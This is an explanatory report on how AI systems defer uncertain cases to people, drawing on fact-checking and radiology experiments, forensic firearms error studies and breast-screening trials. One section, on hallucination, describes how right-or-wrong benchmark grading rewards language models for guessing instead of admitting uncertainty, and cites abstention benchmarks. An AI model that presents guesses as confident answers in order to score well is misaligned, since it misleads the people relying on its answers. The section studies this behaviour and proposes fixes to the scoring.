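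The second stage also tested the method. Predictions based on the first stage came within 1.6 percentage points of the actual accuracy for all five arrangements. The largest error was for people working without the AI, who did better than predicted, probably because statements on which the AI is confident are also somewhat easier for people. The researchers also calculated that a statistical model using both the AI's assessment and the person's would have scored 75.3%, so combining human and machine knowledge, as learning to ask does, would have added little here.

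The range from 0.33 to 0.69 is specific to this experiment. The participants were members of the public who could search the web, while GPT-4o had to work from memory. Newer models have also surpassed GPT-4o. A better AI would be confident about more statements, and people might add less to its judgement on the rest. The official labels used as correct answers are also imperfect. When Agarwal and colleagues checked 50 statements, they disagreed with the label on three and couldn't settle another three.

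### Whether to show the AI's answer

The two experiments seem to disagree about showing the AI's answer on deferred cases, since it reduced accuracy on the wildlife images and made almost no difference in fact-checking. The balance depends on how often the AI is right on the cases where people see its answer. Let $a$ be that share, $g$ the gain in people's accuracy when the answer is right, and $l$ the loss when it is wrong. Showing the answer helps if

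$$a\,g>(1-a)\,l,\qquad\text{that is, if}\qquad a>\frac{l}{g+l}.$$

Showing reviewers the AI's prediction without mentioning the deferral raised their accuracy by 5.1 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 8.7 points when it was wrong. Showing the prediction would therefore help on average only if the AI were right on more than 63% of the wildlife images. Bondi and colleagues had chosen the 80 images so that it was right on exactly half. The AI was right on 57.7% of all the images that the rule deferred, so showing its predictions for all of them would probably still have lowered reviewers' accuracy, but by less than one percentage point on average.

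The threshold can be much lower. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (2025) measured how accurately people interpreted X-rays before and after seeing an AI's feedback. Accuracy rose by 13.4 points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong, which gives a threshold of 26%. For students, the loss was 9.6 points and the threshold was 42%. Committing to an interpretation before seeing the AI's may have protected participants from its errors, although the task and the people also differed.

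The format of the AI's answer probably matters too. The wildlife screen showed "animal" or "no animal" even when the AI's confidence was low. In the fact-checking experiment, people saw a probability, and "57% likely to be true" makes the uncertainty obvious. They could also look for evidence themselves. But the AI's answer didn't clearly help in either experiment on the cases where its confidence was lowest. An office therefore loses little by hiding the answer on deferred cases, at least until the reviewer has recorded their own.

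### Automation bias among professionals

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation and disregard evidence against it. Researchers first described it in aviation. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, takes its clearest estimate of the bias from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. In the experiment, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

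| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Other experiments have found that experience gives more protection. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine readers looked for bulging arteries on brain scans. When the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers rated only 23% of the scans as unremarkable, down from 63% without the AI. Very experienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable with or without it. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026), misleading output nearly halved the accuracy of early radiology trainees on malignant cases, while trainees who had completed a breast-imaging rotation held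 steady. The brain-scan study had only nine readers, so it is weak evidence that experts are immune, and the very experienced radiologists in the mammogram experiment were not immune.

Professionals can also trust an AI too little. In *AI adoption by human experts*, Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026) asked 372 Danish primary care physicians to assess invented patients with possible urinary tract infections, before and after seeing a diagnostic signal. Some physicians learned that the signal came from an AI, and others that it came from a dipstick, a common urine test. The two signals were equally accurate, but physicians changed their beliefs 41% less in response to the AI. An earlier study by Agarwal and other colleagues likewise found that radiologists gave the AI too little weight, although, unlike the amateur fact-checkers, they were not overconfident in their own information.

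These findings are compatible. Anyone who gives weight to an AI that is right 90% of the time will make some extra mistakes on the other 10%, even if relying on it is the best policy. Those mistakes alone therefore don't show whether people relied on the AI too much. For deferral, however, the harm from wrong advice is the more pressing concern, because the AI is most likely to be wrong on the deferred cases.

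### When the AI withholds part of its answer

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested whether clinicians handle a case the AI defers to them as they would without an AI. They gave 259 US clinicians written cases of acute respiratory failure. Its common causes are pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, and a patient can have several at once. An AI scored each cause separately.

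Every clinician treated three patients without the AI and then six with it. One group saw all the scores. For the other group, the message "the model defers to you" replaced the scores that were probably wrong. The researchers used the correct diagnoses to choose these, so the system withheld every wrong prediction and very few right ones, which no real system could manage. The results cover the conditions on which the AI was likely to mislead:

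| | No AI | Scores shown | Scores withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding the scores prevented the extra unnecessary treatments but not the extra missed treatments. The difference in overall accuracy (62% versus 55%) was not statistically significant, but the increase in missed treatments was. Missed treatments are also more worrying here, because leaving these patients untreated may do more harm than treating them unnecessarily.

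Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have taken the message to mean that the AI had found nothing. Each clinician had ticked a box confirming that the AI "may or may not believe the patient has the condition", but they may not have kept this in mind. The scores still on the screen may also have drawn their attention to the other causes. A wildlife image involved only one question, so no other answers could distract people. Missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used a decision-support tool and by 2 points among those who had, but the two groups also differed in age and profession.

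Everyone treated the first patients without AI. Missed treatments then rose by about the same amount in both groups, and fatigue may explain some of that increase. A third group that treated all nine patients without AI would have shown whether it did.

### How often the target appears

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (2022) describes a laboratory experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which participants missed 7% of targets when 50% of images contained one, 16% when 10% did, and 30% when 1% did.

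Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, found the same pattern in a hospital. Over nine months, they added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal work of 14 radiologists, slowly enough that only about 1% of the mammograms showed cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of them later read all 100 mammograms in a single session, knowing it was a study, and missed 12%. Every cancer missed in the clinic was found by at least one of the six. The false alarm rate was 27% in the session and 20% in the clinic, a difference that was not statistically significant. The session also differed from clinical work in other ways, so the frequency of cancer may not fully explain the lower miss rate.

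*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) describes a leading explanation of the effect based on two thresholds: how much evidence a person needs before calling something a target, and how long they search before giving up. Earlier research found that when targets are rare, people mainly demand more evidence, while their ability to tell targets from everything else changes little. A queue with a higher proportion of targets should therefore reduce misses but increase false alarms, without making reviewers better at telling the two apart.

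This gives a rough check on the rule-out simulation, in which radiologists who read 36% fewer mammograms had to find 23% of the cancers they used to miss to break even. Cancer would have appeared in about one in 90 of their remaining mammograms, up from one in 132. In Wolfe's experiment, the miss rate fell by about 14 percentage points when targets became ten times as common. At that rate, the much smaller increase in the simulation would reduce a 30% miss rate by only about 2.4 points, so radiologists would find about 8% of the cancers they used to miss. Results from amateurs searching artificial images are weak evidence of what radiologists would do, and radiologists with fewer mammograms to read might also have more time for each. Still, the increase in cancer frequency alone looks too small for them to break even.

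The effect should go the other way for a person who checks the cases that the AI has cleared. In the same simulation, only about one in 840 of the mammograms that the AI ruled out showed cancer. A radiologist signing off prefilled normal reports for these women would be more likely to miss a cancer, both because cancer is so rare in this group and because automation bias would incline the radiologist to accept the AI's suggestion that there is none.

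Feedback complicates these predictions. According to Caruso and colleagues, the rarity effect appeared in several experiments only when people learned after each case whether they had been right. Without feedback, people in some sorting tasks instead broadened a category as its members became rare. For example, a moderator who sees fewer threats over time might start to count rude messages as threats. Radiologists rarely learn the outcome immediately, yet they missed more cancers in the clinic, perhaps because they already know how rare cancer is.

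None of these experiments followed professionals who spent months reviewing only deferred cases. This work could improve their concentration, as Bondi and colleagues' explanation implies, or tire them. It could also make them too quick to see a problem, which would shrink gains such as CoDoC's reduction in false positives.

### What to tell reviewers

The wildlife experiment supports telling reviewers that the AI has deferred. The clinical experiment suggests that the wording needs care, especially when the AI withholds only part of its answer. A clinician could take "The model defers to you" to mean that the AI found nothing. A message such as "The AI could not assess pneumonia, so check for it yourself" might work better, though Jabbour and colleagues didn't test alternatives. The office could also hide all the scores until the clinician had recorded a diagnosis for each condition, so that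 the scores the AI did give couldn't draw attention away from the other conditions.

Reviewers should also know how common the target is in their queue, because their experience of ordinary cases is a poor guide to a selected list. The fact-checkers who couldn't see individual assessments still learned that 57% of their statements were true. An office that shows the AI's assessments can keep them simple. When people decided every case, seeing one of three average probabilities worked as well as seeing the exact figure for each statement.

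Telling people about the frequency effect may not overcome it. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) notes that the effect also occurs in airport screeners and has been hard to reduce. In laboratory experiments, a short run of cases with frequent targets and immediate feedback made people more willing to report targets afterwards. Evans and colleagues propose routinely including cases with known answers in the normal workload to check accuracy. An office that did this with its deferred cases could give reviewers prompt feedback and learn whether they still perform as well as its deferral rule assumes.

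## Experts and models that decline to answer, and how they are scored

The reviewer may also be unable to classify a deferred case. An injury report can be too vague for anyone to code, and a scan can be too blurred to read. The office can lose much of the benefit of deferral by handling these cases badly.

### When the reviewer can't decide either

The office with 100,000 injury reports a year deferred 10,000 of them to its coders and had 3,000 errors, 2,000 by the classifier and 1,000 by the coders. Suppose the coders may now decline to choose a code, and they do so for the 1,500 reports they find hardest, which account for 600 of their errors.

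| What happens to the 1,500 reports | Wrong answers overall | No answer |
|---|---|---|
| Coders have to choose a code | 3,000 | 0 |
| Coders leave them undecided | 2,400 | 1,500 |
| The office applies a default code that is right half the time | 3,150 | 0 |
| The office phones the employers, then gets 95% right | 2,475 | 0 |

The coders' guesses would have been right 60% of the time, so replacing them with a less accurate default makes the records worse. Phoning the employers works because it adds information. Forensic firearms examiners, who compare the marks that guns leave on bullets and cartridge cases, can also get more information by firing more test rounds if the police have the gun.

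A second reader adds no new evidence about the case, but may notice something the first one missed. Passing a case around until somebody answers is dangerous, however, because it returns the office to forced classification, with the boldest reader making the decision. If each reader is willing to answer half of such cases, four readers in turn will leave only about 6% undecided.

A panel avoids relying on one person, but experts often disagree about hard cases. Monson, Smith and Peters (2022), in *Accuracy of comparison decisions by forensic firearms examiners*, describe a study in which 13 examiners judged 20 sets and were unanimous on only seven, all of them true matches. They also describe a palm-print study with 226 examiners. In 45 instances, an examiner declared a match when the consensus was that the prints had different sources. The examiner was right in 36 of these, so a majority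 vote would have discarded 36 correct answers.

If the case can't wait, the office has to apply a default label, and it can choose the one with the lower expected cost. In the earlier example, a missed abnormality cost £1,000 and a false alarm £100, so treating an undecided image as abnormal is cheaper whenever the chance of an abnormality is above 9%. The record should still mark the case as "indeterminate, default applied". Otherwise the default will enter the next training set as an expert's judgement. Novel cases should also go in the anomaly store.

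### The Ames firearms studies

Firearms examiners can formally abstain by answering "inconclusive". On their professional association's scale, "identification" means that the same gun left both sets of marks, and "elimination" means that it didn't. Between these are three grades of "inconclusive": A for some agreement between the marks, B for evidence that favors neither conclusion, and C for some disagreement.

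Two studies with Ames Laboratory, a US Department of Energy facility, measured how often examiners use these answers. *A Study of False-Positive and False-Negative Error Rates in Cartridge Case Comparisons* (Baldwin, Bajic and colleagues, 2014) tested 218 examiners on cartridge cases from 25 new pistols of one model. Each examiner received 15 sets, each with one questioned case to compare with three cases from a known gun. The known gun had fired the questioned case in five sets, and a different gun had fired it in the other ten.

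The later study, run with the FBI, had 173 examiners and 8,640 comparisons. It used guns and steel ammunition that tend to leave poor marks. Examiners in both studies were told to skip their laboratories' usual checks by colleagues.

| Comparison | Number | Wrong | Inconclusive | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baldwin and colleagues: cartridge cases, different guns | 2,178 | 1.0% | 33.7% | 65.2% |
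| Baldwin and colleagues: cartridge cases, same gun | 1,090 | 0.4% | 1.0% | 98.6% |
| Monson and colleagues: bullets, different guns | 2,842 | 0.7% | 65.5% | 33.8% |
| Monson and colleagues: bullets, same gun | 1,405 | 2.9% | 20.5% | 76.6% |
| Monson and colleagues: cartridge cases, different guns | 2,835 | 0.9% | 50.6% | 48.5% |
| Monson and colleagues: cartridge cases, same gun | 1,420 | 1.8% | 23.9% | 74.4% |

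Examiners rarely declared a false match, but in the FBI study they reached no conclusion on more than half the comparisons between different guns.

Some of this abstention was due to policy. In the study by Baldwin and colleagues, when the guns were different, 96 examiners never answered "inconclusive" and 45 gave that answer all ten times. Those 45 gave 450 of the 735 inconclusive answers. Some participants explained that they couldn't eliminate a gun when all the guns and ammunition were of the same type, so "inconclusive" was their only alternative to a match. In the FBI study, 7% of examiners came from laboratories that don't allow eliminations based on fine marks alone.

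Five examiners made 20 of the 22 false matches that Baldwin and colleagues recorded. David Kaye, a legal scholar, calculates that if examiners err independently, a blind check by a second examiner would cut a false-match rate of 1.52% to 0.0231%, which is 1.52% squared. But their errors may not be independent, because some comparisons are harder than others. Suppose all the errors come from the hardest 10% of comparisons, on which every examiner is wrong 10% of the time. The average error rate is then 1%. Squaring it gives 0.01%, but two examiners would both be wrong on 0.1% of comparisons.

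### Three error rates from the same answers

Suppose examiners compare 1,000 pairs of items from different sources. They declare 10 wrong matches, call 340 pairs inconclusive and correctly exclude 650.

| How the inconclusives count | Calculation | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| As acceptable answers | 10 ÷ 1,000 | 1.0% |
| Not at all | 10 ÷ 660 | 1.5% |
| As errors | 350 ÷ 1,000 | 35% |

These invented numbers are close to the results of Baldwin and colleagues. The rates for bullets in the FBI study are even further apart, at 0.7%, 2.0% and 66%. According to *Shining a Light on Forensic Black-Box Studies* (2022), forensic studies almost always count inconclusives as correct. But *Psychometric Analysis of Forensic Examiner Behavior* (2019) explains that the FBI's study of 169 fingerprint examiners excluded inconclusives when calculating its rates of 0.1% for false positives and 7.5% for false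 negatives. The fingerprint and firearms rates are therefore calculated differently.

Monson and colleagues argue that an inconclusive finding isn't an error, because the examiner makes no claim about whether the items match. Damage, dirt or corrosion can leave too few marks to support a conclusion, and by admitting this, the examiner avoids a guess that could help convict an innocent person.

Albright and Scurich (2024), in *A call for open science in forensics*, reply that a low error rate based only on conclusive answers is circular, since examiners do well on the comparisons they find easier to judge. They also point out that the rate depends on how sure each examiner must be before giving a conclusive answer. An examiner who is worried about a test can lower their error rate by answering "inconclusive" more often, without getting better at comparing bullets.

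Both arguments are right, and they conflict only if the results must be reported as a single number. An examiner has coverage and selective error, just as a classifier does. For bullets from different guns in the FBI study, coverage was 35% and selective error was 2.0%. Publishing both figures shows how much the examiners left undecided without counting their caution as a mistake.

The grades of inconclusive allow a rough estimate of the effects of forced classification. If every grade A answer had become an identification, the false-match rate for bullets would have risen from 0.7% to 10.1%. If every grade C answer had become an elimination, correct exclusions would have risen from 34% to 60%, and wrong eliminations of the right gun from 2.9% to 5.5%. The option to abstain therefore probably prevented many false matches, so the 0.7% rate is not a measure of how well examiners would do if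 they had to decide every bullet.

An inconclusive answer can also be evidence. In the study by Baldwin and colleagues, it was about 33 times as likely when the guns were different as when they were the same. In the FBI study, it was about three times as likely for bullets and twice as likely for cartridge cases. The ratio depends on laboratory policy, but in both studies it was evidence in the suspect's favour. Grade A ("some agreement") was especially misleading for bullets because it sounds incriminating, but examiners gave it for 9.4% of bullets from different guns and 9.0% from the same gun.

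It is unclear how well these figures apply to real cases. *Accuracy, Repeatability, and Reproducibility of Firearm Comparisons Part 1* (2021), a technical account of the FBI study, reports that participants complained that they couldn't fire extra test rounds, as they might in a real case. That restriction probably increased the number of inconclusive answers. Albright and Scurich note that many of the non-matching pairs differed in obvious features and were easy to exclude, which would lower the measured false-match rate. The examiners were also volunteers who knew they were taking part in a study.

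### "Cannot tell" in training labels

People who label training data also meet cases they can't decide. *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (2026) describes a project in which labellers looked at images of digits and answered "yes", "no" or "unsure" for each digit from 0 to 9. The project's design draws on survey research, which found that people who can tick several options tend to pick the first plausible one and neglect the rest. The same research suggests that offering "unsure" doesn't make people careless, and that the cases they mark "unsure" are also hard for models. If so, reviewers will be unable to decide a larger share of deferred cases than of ordinary ones.

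An "unsure" option changes the agreement between labellers in the same way that inconclusive answers change an error rate. Suppose two people label 100 images of digits. They agree on the 80 clear ones, and on the other 20 each guesses independently between a 3 and a 5. They will agree on about 90 images, and each will get about 10 wrong. If both answer "unsure" on the 20 hard images, they agree on all 100 but provide only 80 usable labels.

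High agreement doesn't always mean that labels are good. *On Crowdsourcing Task Design for Discourse Relation Annotation* (2024) compared two ways of labelling how passages of text relate to each other, for example as cause or contrast. Workers either chose freely how to express the link or picked from a fixed list. This differs from adding a "cannot tell" option, but it measures one effect of forcing a choice. Workers agreed less with the fixed list but recognised a wider range of relations, and half the relation types in the combined forced-choice labels never appeared in the free-choice ones. Free choice produced agreement partly because workers kept giving the same few answers. The two methods produced the same main label for only 42.5% of items.

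The effect on a model depends on what its developer does with the unsure cases. Dropping the 20 hard images removes the wrong labels, but it also removes every example of an unreadable digit, so the trained model may label such images confidently. Keeping them with a soft label, such as "50% 3, 50% 5", teaches the model to have low confidence on such images. Keeping them as a separate "unsure" class teaches it to abstain. If the labellers had instead been forced to choose, and had labelled half the images 3 and half 5, a model with enough similar examples could still learn that the two digits are equally likely, but not whether the labellers had disagreed about what they saw or had seen nothing useful.

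### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Language models often produce plausible falsehoods, known as hallucinations, when "I don't know" would be better. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked a model for Kalai's birthday three times, requesting an answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong.

Their explanation begins with pretraining, in which a model learns to imitate a large body of text. They prove a link between producing false statements and failing to recognise them. Take a test in which half the statements are valid and half are errors. Roughly,

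$$\text{rate of false statements produced}\;\gtrsim\;2\times\text{rate of mistakes on the test}.$$

The exact bound subtracts two terms, one for poor calibration and one for the number of valid statements relative to errors. Both are small for birthdays, where each person has one correct date and 364 wrong ones. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't infer a birthday from other facts. If 20% of birthdays in the training text appear only once, a pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

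Later training could teach the model to abstain on these questions, but most tests of language models give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that always guesses will therefore score at least as well as one that has the same knowledge but admits uncertainty. Kalai and colleagues want developers to change the scoring of the main tests, because adding a few tests for hallucination won't outweigh the many that reward guessing.

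The reward for guessing varies a lot. A random guess earns an average of 0.25 points on a multiple-choice question with four options, but less than 0.003 points on a question about someone's birthday. Right-or-wrong grading doesn't discourage made-up birthdays, but such a small reward can't be the main reason that models produce them.

A penalty for wrong answers removes the incentive. Let a correct answer earn 1 point, an abstention 0, and a wrong answer lose $t/(1-t)$ points, where $t$ is a threshold that the grader announces in advance. If an answer has probability $p$ of being right, its expected score is

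$$p-(1-p)\frac{t}{1-t}=\frac{p-t}{1-t}.$$

Answering has a positive expected score only if confidence $p$ exceeds the threshold $t$. A wrong answer loses 1 point at $t=0.5$, 3 points at $t=0.75$ and 9 points at $t=0.9$. At $t=0$ a wrong answer loses nothing, as in ordinary right-or-wrong grading. Answering only when $p>t$ is Chow's rule with an abstention penalty of $1-t$.

The same rule can score the invented firearms comparisons. At $t=0.9$, each wrong match loses 9 points, so 650 correct exclusions and 10 wrong matches earn 650 − 90 = 560 points. At $t=0.99$, each wrong match loses 99 points, so the total falls to −340, which is worse than calling every pair inconclusive. Whether the examiners did well depends on how much worse a wrong match is than no answer.

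*KGHaluBench* (2026), a test of factual knowledge, includes results for two models that right-or-wrong grading can't distinguish. The test sorts responses into those that match a description of the subject, those that don't, and abstentions. The scores below are points per 100 questions.

| | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Matching answers | 38.8% | 38.8% |
| Hallucinations | 30.0% | 58.7% |
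| Abstentions | 31.2% | 2.5% |
| Score with no penalty | 38.8 | 38.8 |
| Score at $t=0.5$ | 8.8 | −19.9 |
| Score at $t=0.75$ | −51.2 | −137.2 |

Llama is clearly the better model if errors matter, although at $t=0.75$ both models would have scored higher by declining every question. GPT-5-Mini declined about half the questions in the same test, which *KGHaluBench* treats as a loss of usefulness. Whether that is too many also depends on the threshold. At $t=0.75$, a model should decline a question it has a 70% chance of answering correctly, but at $t=0.5$ it should answer.

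Like any confidence threshold, $t$ works only if the model is calibrated. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) proposes training models to state their confidence accurately. The reward for a correct answer is still 1, but the model loses the squared gap between its stated confidence $q$ and the result (1 if right, 0 if wrong). The expected reward is

$$p-\big[p(1-q)^2+(1-p)q^2\big],$$

which is highest when $q=p$. At that point it equals $p^2$, so even a doubtful answer earns something. This reward doesn't teach the model to abstain. It produces an answer with an honest confidence attached, and each user can then choose a threshold.

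### Questions with no answer

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 language models on 20 data sets that included questions a model should decline to answer because the answer is unknown, the premise is false or details are missing. Larger models were hardly better at abstaining. Extra training in step-by-step reasoning made abstention worse by 24% on average, even in mathematics and science. This fits the argument about grading, since such training usually rewards only a correct final answer, but it doesn't test that argument directly because reasoning training changes more than the reward.

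Models may be worse at reporting that a question is unanswerable than at detecting it. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found internal signs that reasoning models distinguish solvable from unsolvable problems, even when they go on to answer the unsolvable ones. A separate rejector could perhaps use those signs. If a question is unanswerable because a detail is missing, though, the system should ask for that detail rather than rely on a higher confidence threshold.

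More recent tests ask about invented things, so any substantive answer must be wrong. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* gave 57 models 200 made-up microbe names to classify and allowed the answer "NA". The models answered "NA" 66% of the time and assigned the microbe to a category 33.6% of the time. The error rate ranged from 0.5% for gpt-5-nano to 92% for llama-3.2-3b-instruct, with gpt-5 at about 2.5%. Offering "NA" therefore works well with some models but is nearly useless with others.

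These figures can't show whether a model recognises invented names or just abstains often, since a program that always printed "NA" would get a perfect score. *PhantomBench* (2026) found that models which abstained more on non-existent concepts also tended to abstain more on real ones. An office testing a language model as a classifier should therefore use both real and invented cases and report the abstention rate for each.

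The wording of the question also affects whether a model declines to answer. In *PhantomBench*, models accepted 16.2% of made-up concepts as real when asked whether the concepts existed, but invented a meaning for 33.4% when asked what they meant. The question "Which of these codes fits the report?" similarly implies that one does. Asking first whether any code fits might produce fewer forced answers, though an office would need to test this on its own reports.

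## A randomised trial and live programmes in breast screening

Live programmes, unlike simulations and short experiments, show how radiologists work with an AI over months of ordinary screening. In many European programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram. If either finds something suspicious, a consensus meeting can decide whether to recall the woman for further tests. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, cite a meta-analysis in which double reading found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading, or one extra cancer for about 2,300 second readings. Many countries are short of breast radiologists to do these readings.

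### Who read what in MASAI

Lång and colleagues' study, MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), is a randomised trial within Sweden's national screening programme. After each mammogram, a computer randomly assigned the woman to standard double reading or AI-supported reading. In the AI group, a commercial system called Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10, calibrated so that about a tenth of examinations got each score. The score determined how many radiologists read the images and whether they saw the system's marks on suspicious areas.

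| Risk score | Share of examinations | Readers | What the readers saw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | about 70% | 1 | Score |
| 8–9 | about 20% | 1 | Score and marks |
| 10 | about 10% | 2 | Score and marks |

Readers first looked at the images without the marks, then with them. Their instructions were to recall women in the top 1% of risk unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. Only radiologists with more than two years' experience could read alone.

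The AI sorted examinations by the risk of cancer, not by its own uncertainty. An image with an obvious tumour scores 10 and gets two readers, although the AI has little doubt about it. The AI would have decided that case itself under the rule that Leibig and colleagues simulated. For most mammograms, sorting by risk and sorting by uncertainty give a similar order, because cancer is so rare that a higher score usually means more doubt as well as more risk. But neither method reliably picks out novel cases, and a tumour unlike any in the training data could score 2. Of the possible criteria for sending a case to a person, MASAI's is closest to the risk of serious harm.

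At least one radiologist read every examination, so the AI's coverage was zero. MASAI tested whether one reader is enough for low-risk women, but it did not test having the AI read their examinations alone.

### What the interval cancers establish

An interval cancer is one diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next screening appointment. These cancers tend to be more aggressive than those found at screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom, Josefsson and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results of the trial, which randomised 105,934 women.

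| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The ratio of the interval cancer rates was 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, designed to rule out a result worse than a set limit. Lång and colleagues had set the limit at 20% more interval cancers, taking into account how much reading the AI would save. The top of the confidence interval, 18% more, is just inside that limit, so AI-supported reading met the trial's criterion for non-inferiority.

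Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* announced "12 per cent fewer interval cancers", and The Straits Times' *AI screening helps catch aggressive breast cancers earlier, Swedish trial finds* also reported a rate about 12% lower. In the trial, 82 women had interval cancers with AI and 93 without, so the figure is correct for these women, but it doesn't establish that AI-supported reading prevents interval cancers. The confidence interval for the AI group runs from about 60 to about 110 interval cancers, compared with the 93 in the control group. If the two workflows had identical effects, a gap at least this large would appear in about 41% of such trials.

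MASAI was also far too small to reliably detect a 12% reduction. By a standard calculation, a trial would need about 590,000 women in each group, 11 times as many as MASAI had, to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The AI group also had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 against 89) and fewer of the more aggressive subtypes (43 against 59), but Gommers and colleagues report these differences only descriptively.

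The rise in sensitivity is statistically significant, but most of it comes from the cancers found at screening. The percentages imply about 338 such cancers with AI and 262 without, which matches the 29% increase that Lund University reports for the whole trial. Sensitivity rises when screening finds more cancers, even if the number of interval cancers stays the same. If both groups had had 93 interval cancers, sensitivity in the AI group would still have been about 78%.

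The AI group therefore had about 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer interval cancers. Randomisation should have given both groups about the same number of tumours. Chance may explain some of the difference, but many of the extra cancers were probably ones that standard screening would have found in a later round, or that would never have caused symptoms. Finding the second kind is called overdiagnosis, and it leads to treatment that doesn't benefit the woman. Among the first 80,000 women, 22 of the 41 extra cancers were in situ, meaning they had not spread into surrounding tissue. Lund University describes the additional cancers in the full trial as mostly small invasive ones. Two years of follow-up is too short to show how many of the extra cancers would have caused symptoms.

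### Sorting or marks

The reduction in reading work comes from the sorting. If 90% of examinations have one reader and 10% have two, the average is 1.1 readings per woman. Among the first 80,000 women, the actual average, including readings at consensus meetings, was 1.16 with AI and 2.08 without, a reduction of 44%.

The sorting is less likely to explain the extra cancers found, because removing the second reader from nine in ten examinations should, if anything, cause a few to be missed. The marks could have offset this by showing readers tumours they would have overlooked. But readers also saw the risk scores, and the instruction about the top 1% may have led them to recall women they would otherwise have cleared.

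Sorting could still have helped by concentrating the cancers. In earlier studies of the same version of the AI, 87% to 90% of the cancers found at screening had a score of 10. At that share and the control group's detection rate, about one in 22 of the examinations with two readers would have contained a cancer, compared with about one in 1,500 of the others. People miss fewer targets when targets are common, so readers may have done better on the first group and worse on the second.

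MASAI can't separate these effects because the AI group got all the changes at once. A trial with four groups could separate them by giving one group sorting, one marks, one both and one neither. *A Randomized Controlled Trial Comparing Screening Mammography With and Without Assistance* (Elmore and Miglioretti, 2025) sets out the protocol for a US trial that should give a cleaner estimate of how AI assistance affects readers.

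Lång warns against applying the result to other workflows. In Healio's *Q&A* (2025), she said that a few prospective trials with different reading protocols had found increases in cancer detection of only about 4% to 6%.

### A "normal" tag and a safety net in Germany

The German PRAIM study used a workflow closer to the two-threshold rule that Leibig and colleagues simulated. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) analysed the examinations of 461,818 women at 12 screening sites. Two radiologists still read every mammogram, and each could choose to use ordinary software or a viewer with AI support.

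The AI tagged 57% of the examinations as "normal", and the tag appeared in the viewing software's worklist before the radiologist opened the images. For the most suspicious 1.5%, the software displayed an alert only if the radiologist judged the examination normal. The alert showed the suspicious area and prompted the radiologist to reconsider. Eisemann and colleagues call this the safety net. The AI abstained on the remaining examinations, about four in ten.

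An examination belonged to the AI group if at least one of its two readers had used the AI viewer, so group assignment was not random. Many radiologists chose their software after seeing the AI's tag. They read examinations tagged "normal" in the AI viewer and moved to their usual software for the others, partly because that software could enlarge all four images together. This left the control group with a disproportionate share of suspicious examinations. Eisemann and colleagues hadn't expected this, and changed their analysis to adjust for the AI's tag and for which radiologists had read the images.

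| Per 1,000 women | AI group | Control group | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, unadjusted | 6.4 | 6.0 | +8% |
| Cancers found, adjusted | 6.7 | 5.7 | +18% |
| Recalls, unadjusted | 44.5 | 38.4 | +16% |
| Recalls, adjusted | 37.4 | 38.3 | −2.5% |

The adjustment more than doubles the gain in detection and turns a large increase in recalls into a small decrease. The change in detection is in the expected direction, since the control group's images were more suspicious. Correcting that imbalance alone should have widened the gap in recalls, so differences between pairs of readers must explain most of the change in recalls. Eisemann and colleagues ran several checks, including one in which a pretend intervention correctly appeared to have almost no effect. The adjusted figures are probably nearer the truth than the raw ones, but unlike MASAI's comparison, they depend on the statistical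 model.

The safety net gives more direct evidence about alerts. Radiologists saw 2,233 alerts, accepted about half of them, and later found 204 cancers in those women. This equals 0.8 per 1,000 women in the AI group, most of the adjusted gain of 1.0. The 204 is better read as an upper limit on the extra cancers found because of alerts. Eisemann and colleagues say that these cancers would otherwise have gone undetected, but the other reader could have caught some of them. The result still supports the idea that most of the extra detection comes from prompting readers rather than sorting the list. As in MASAI, some of the extra cancers may not have needed finding, since in situ cancers account for 0.6 of the additional 1.0 per 1,000.

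Radiologists found 20 cancers among the 154,891 examinations tagged "normal" in the AI group, or about one in 7,700. If both readers averaged 39 seconds per examination, the average for these examinations in the AI viewer, they spent a combined 170 hours or so reading for each cancer found.

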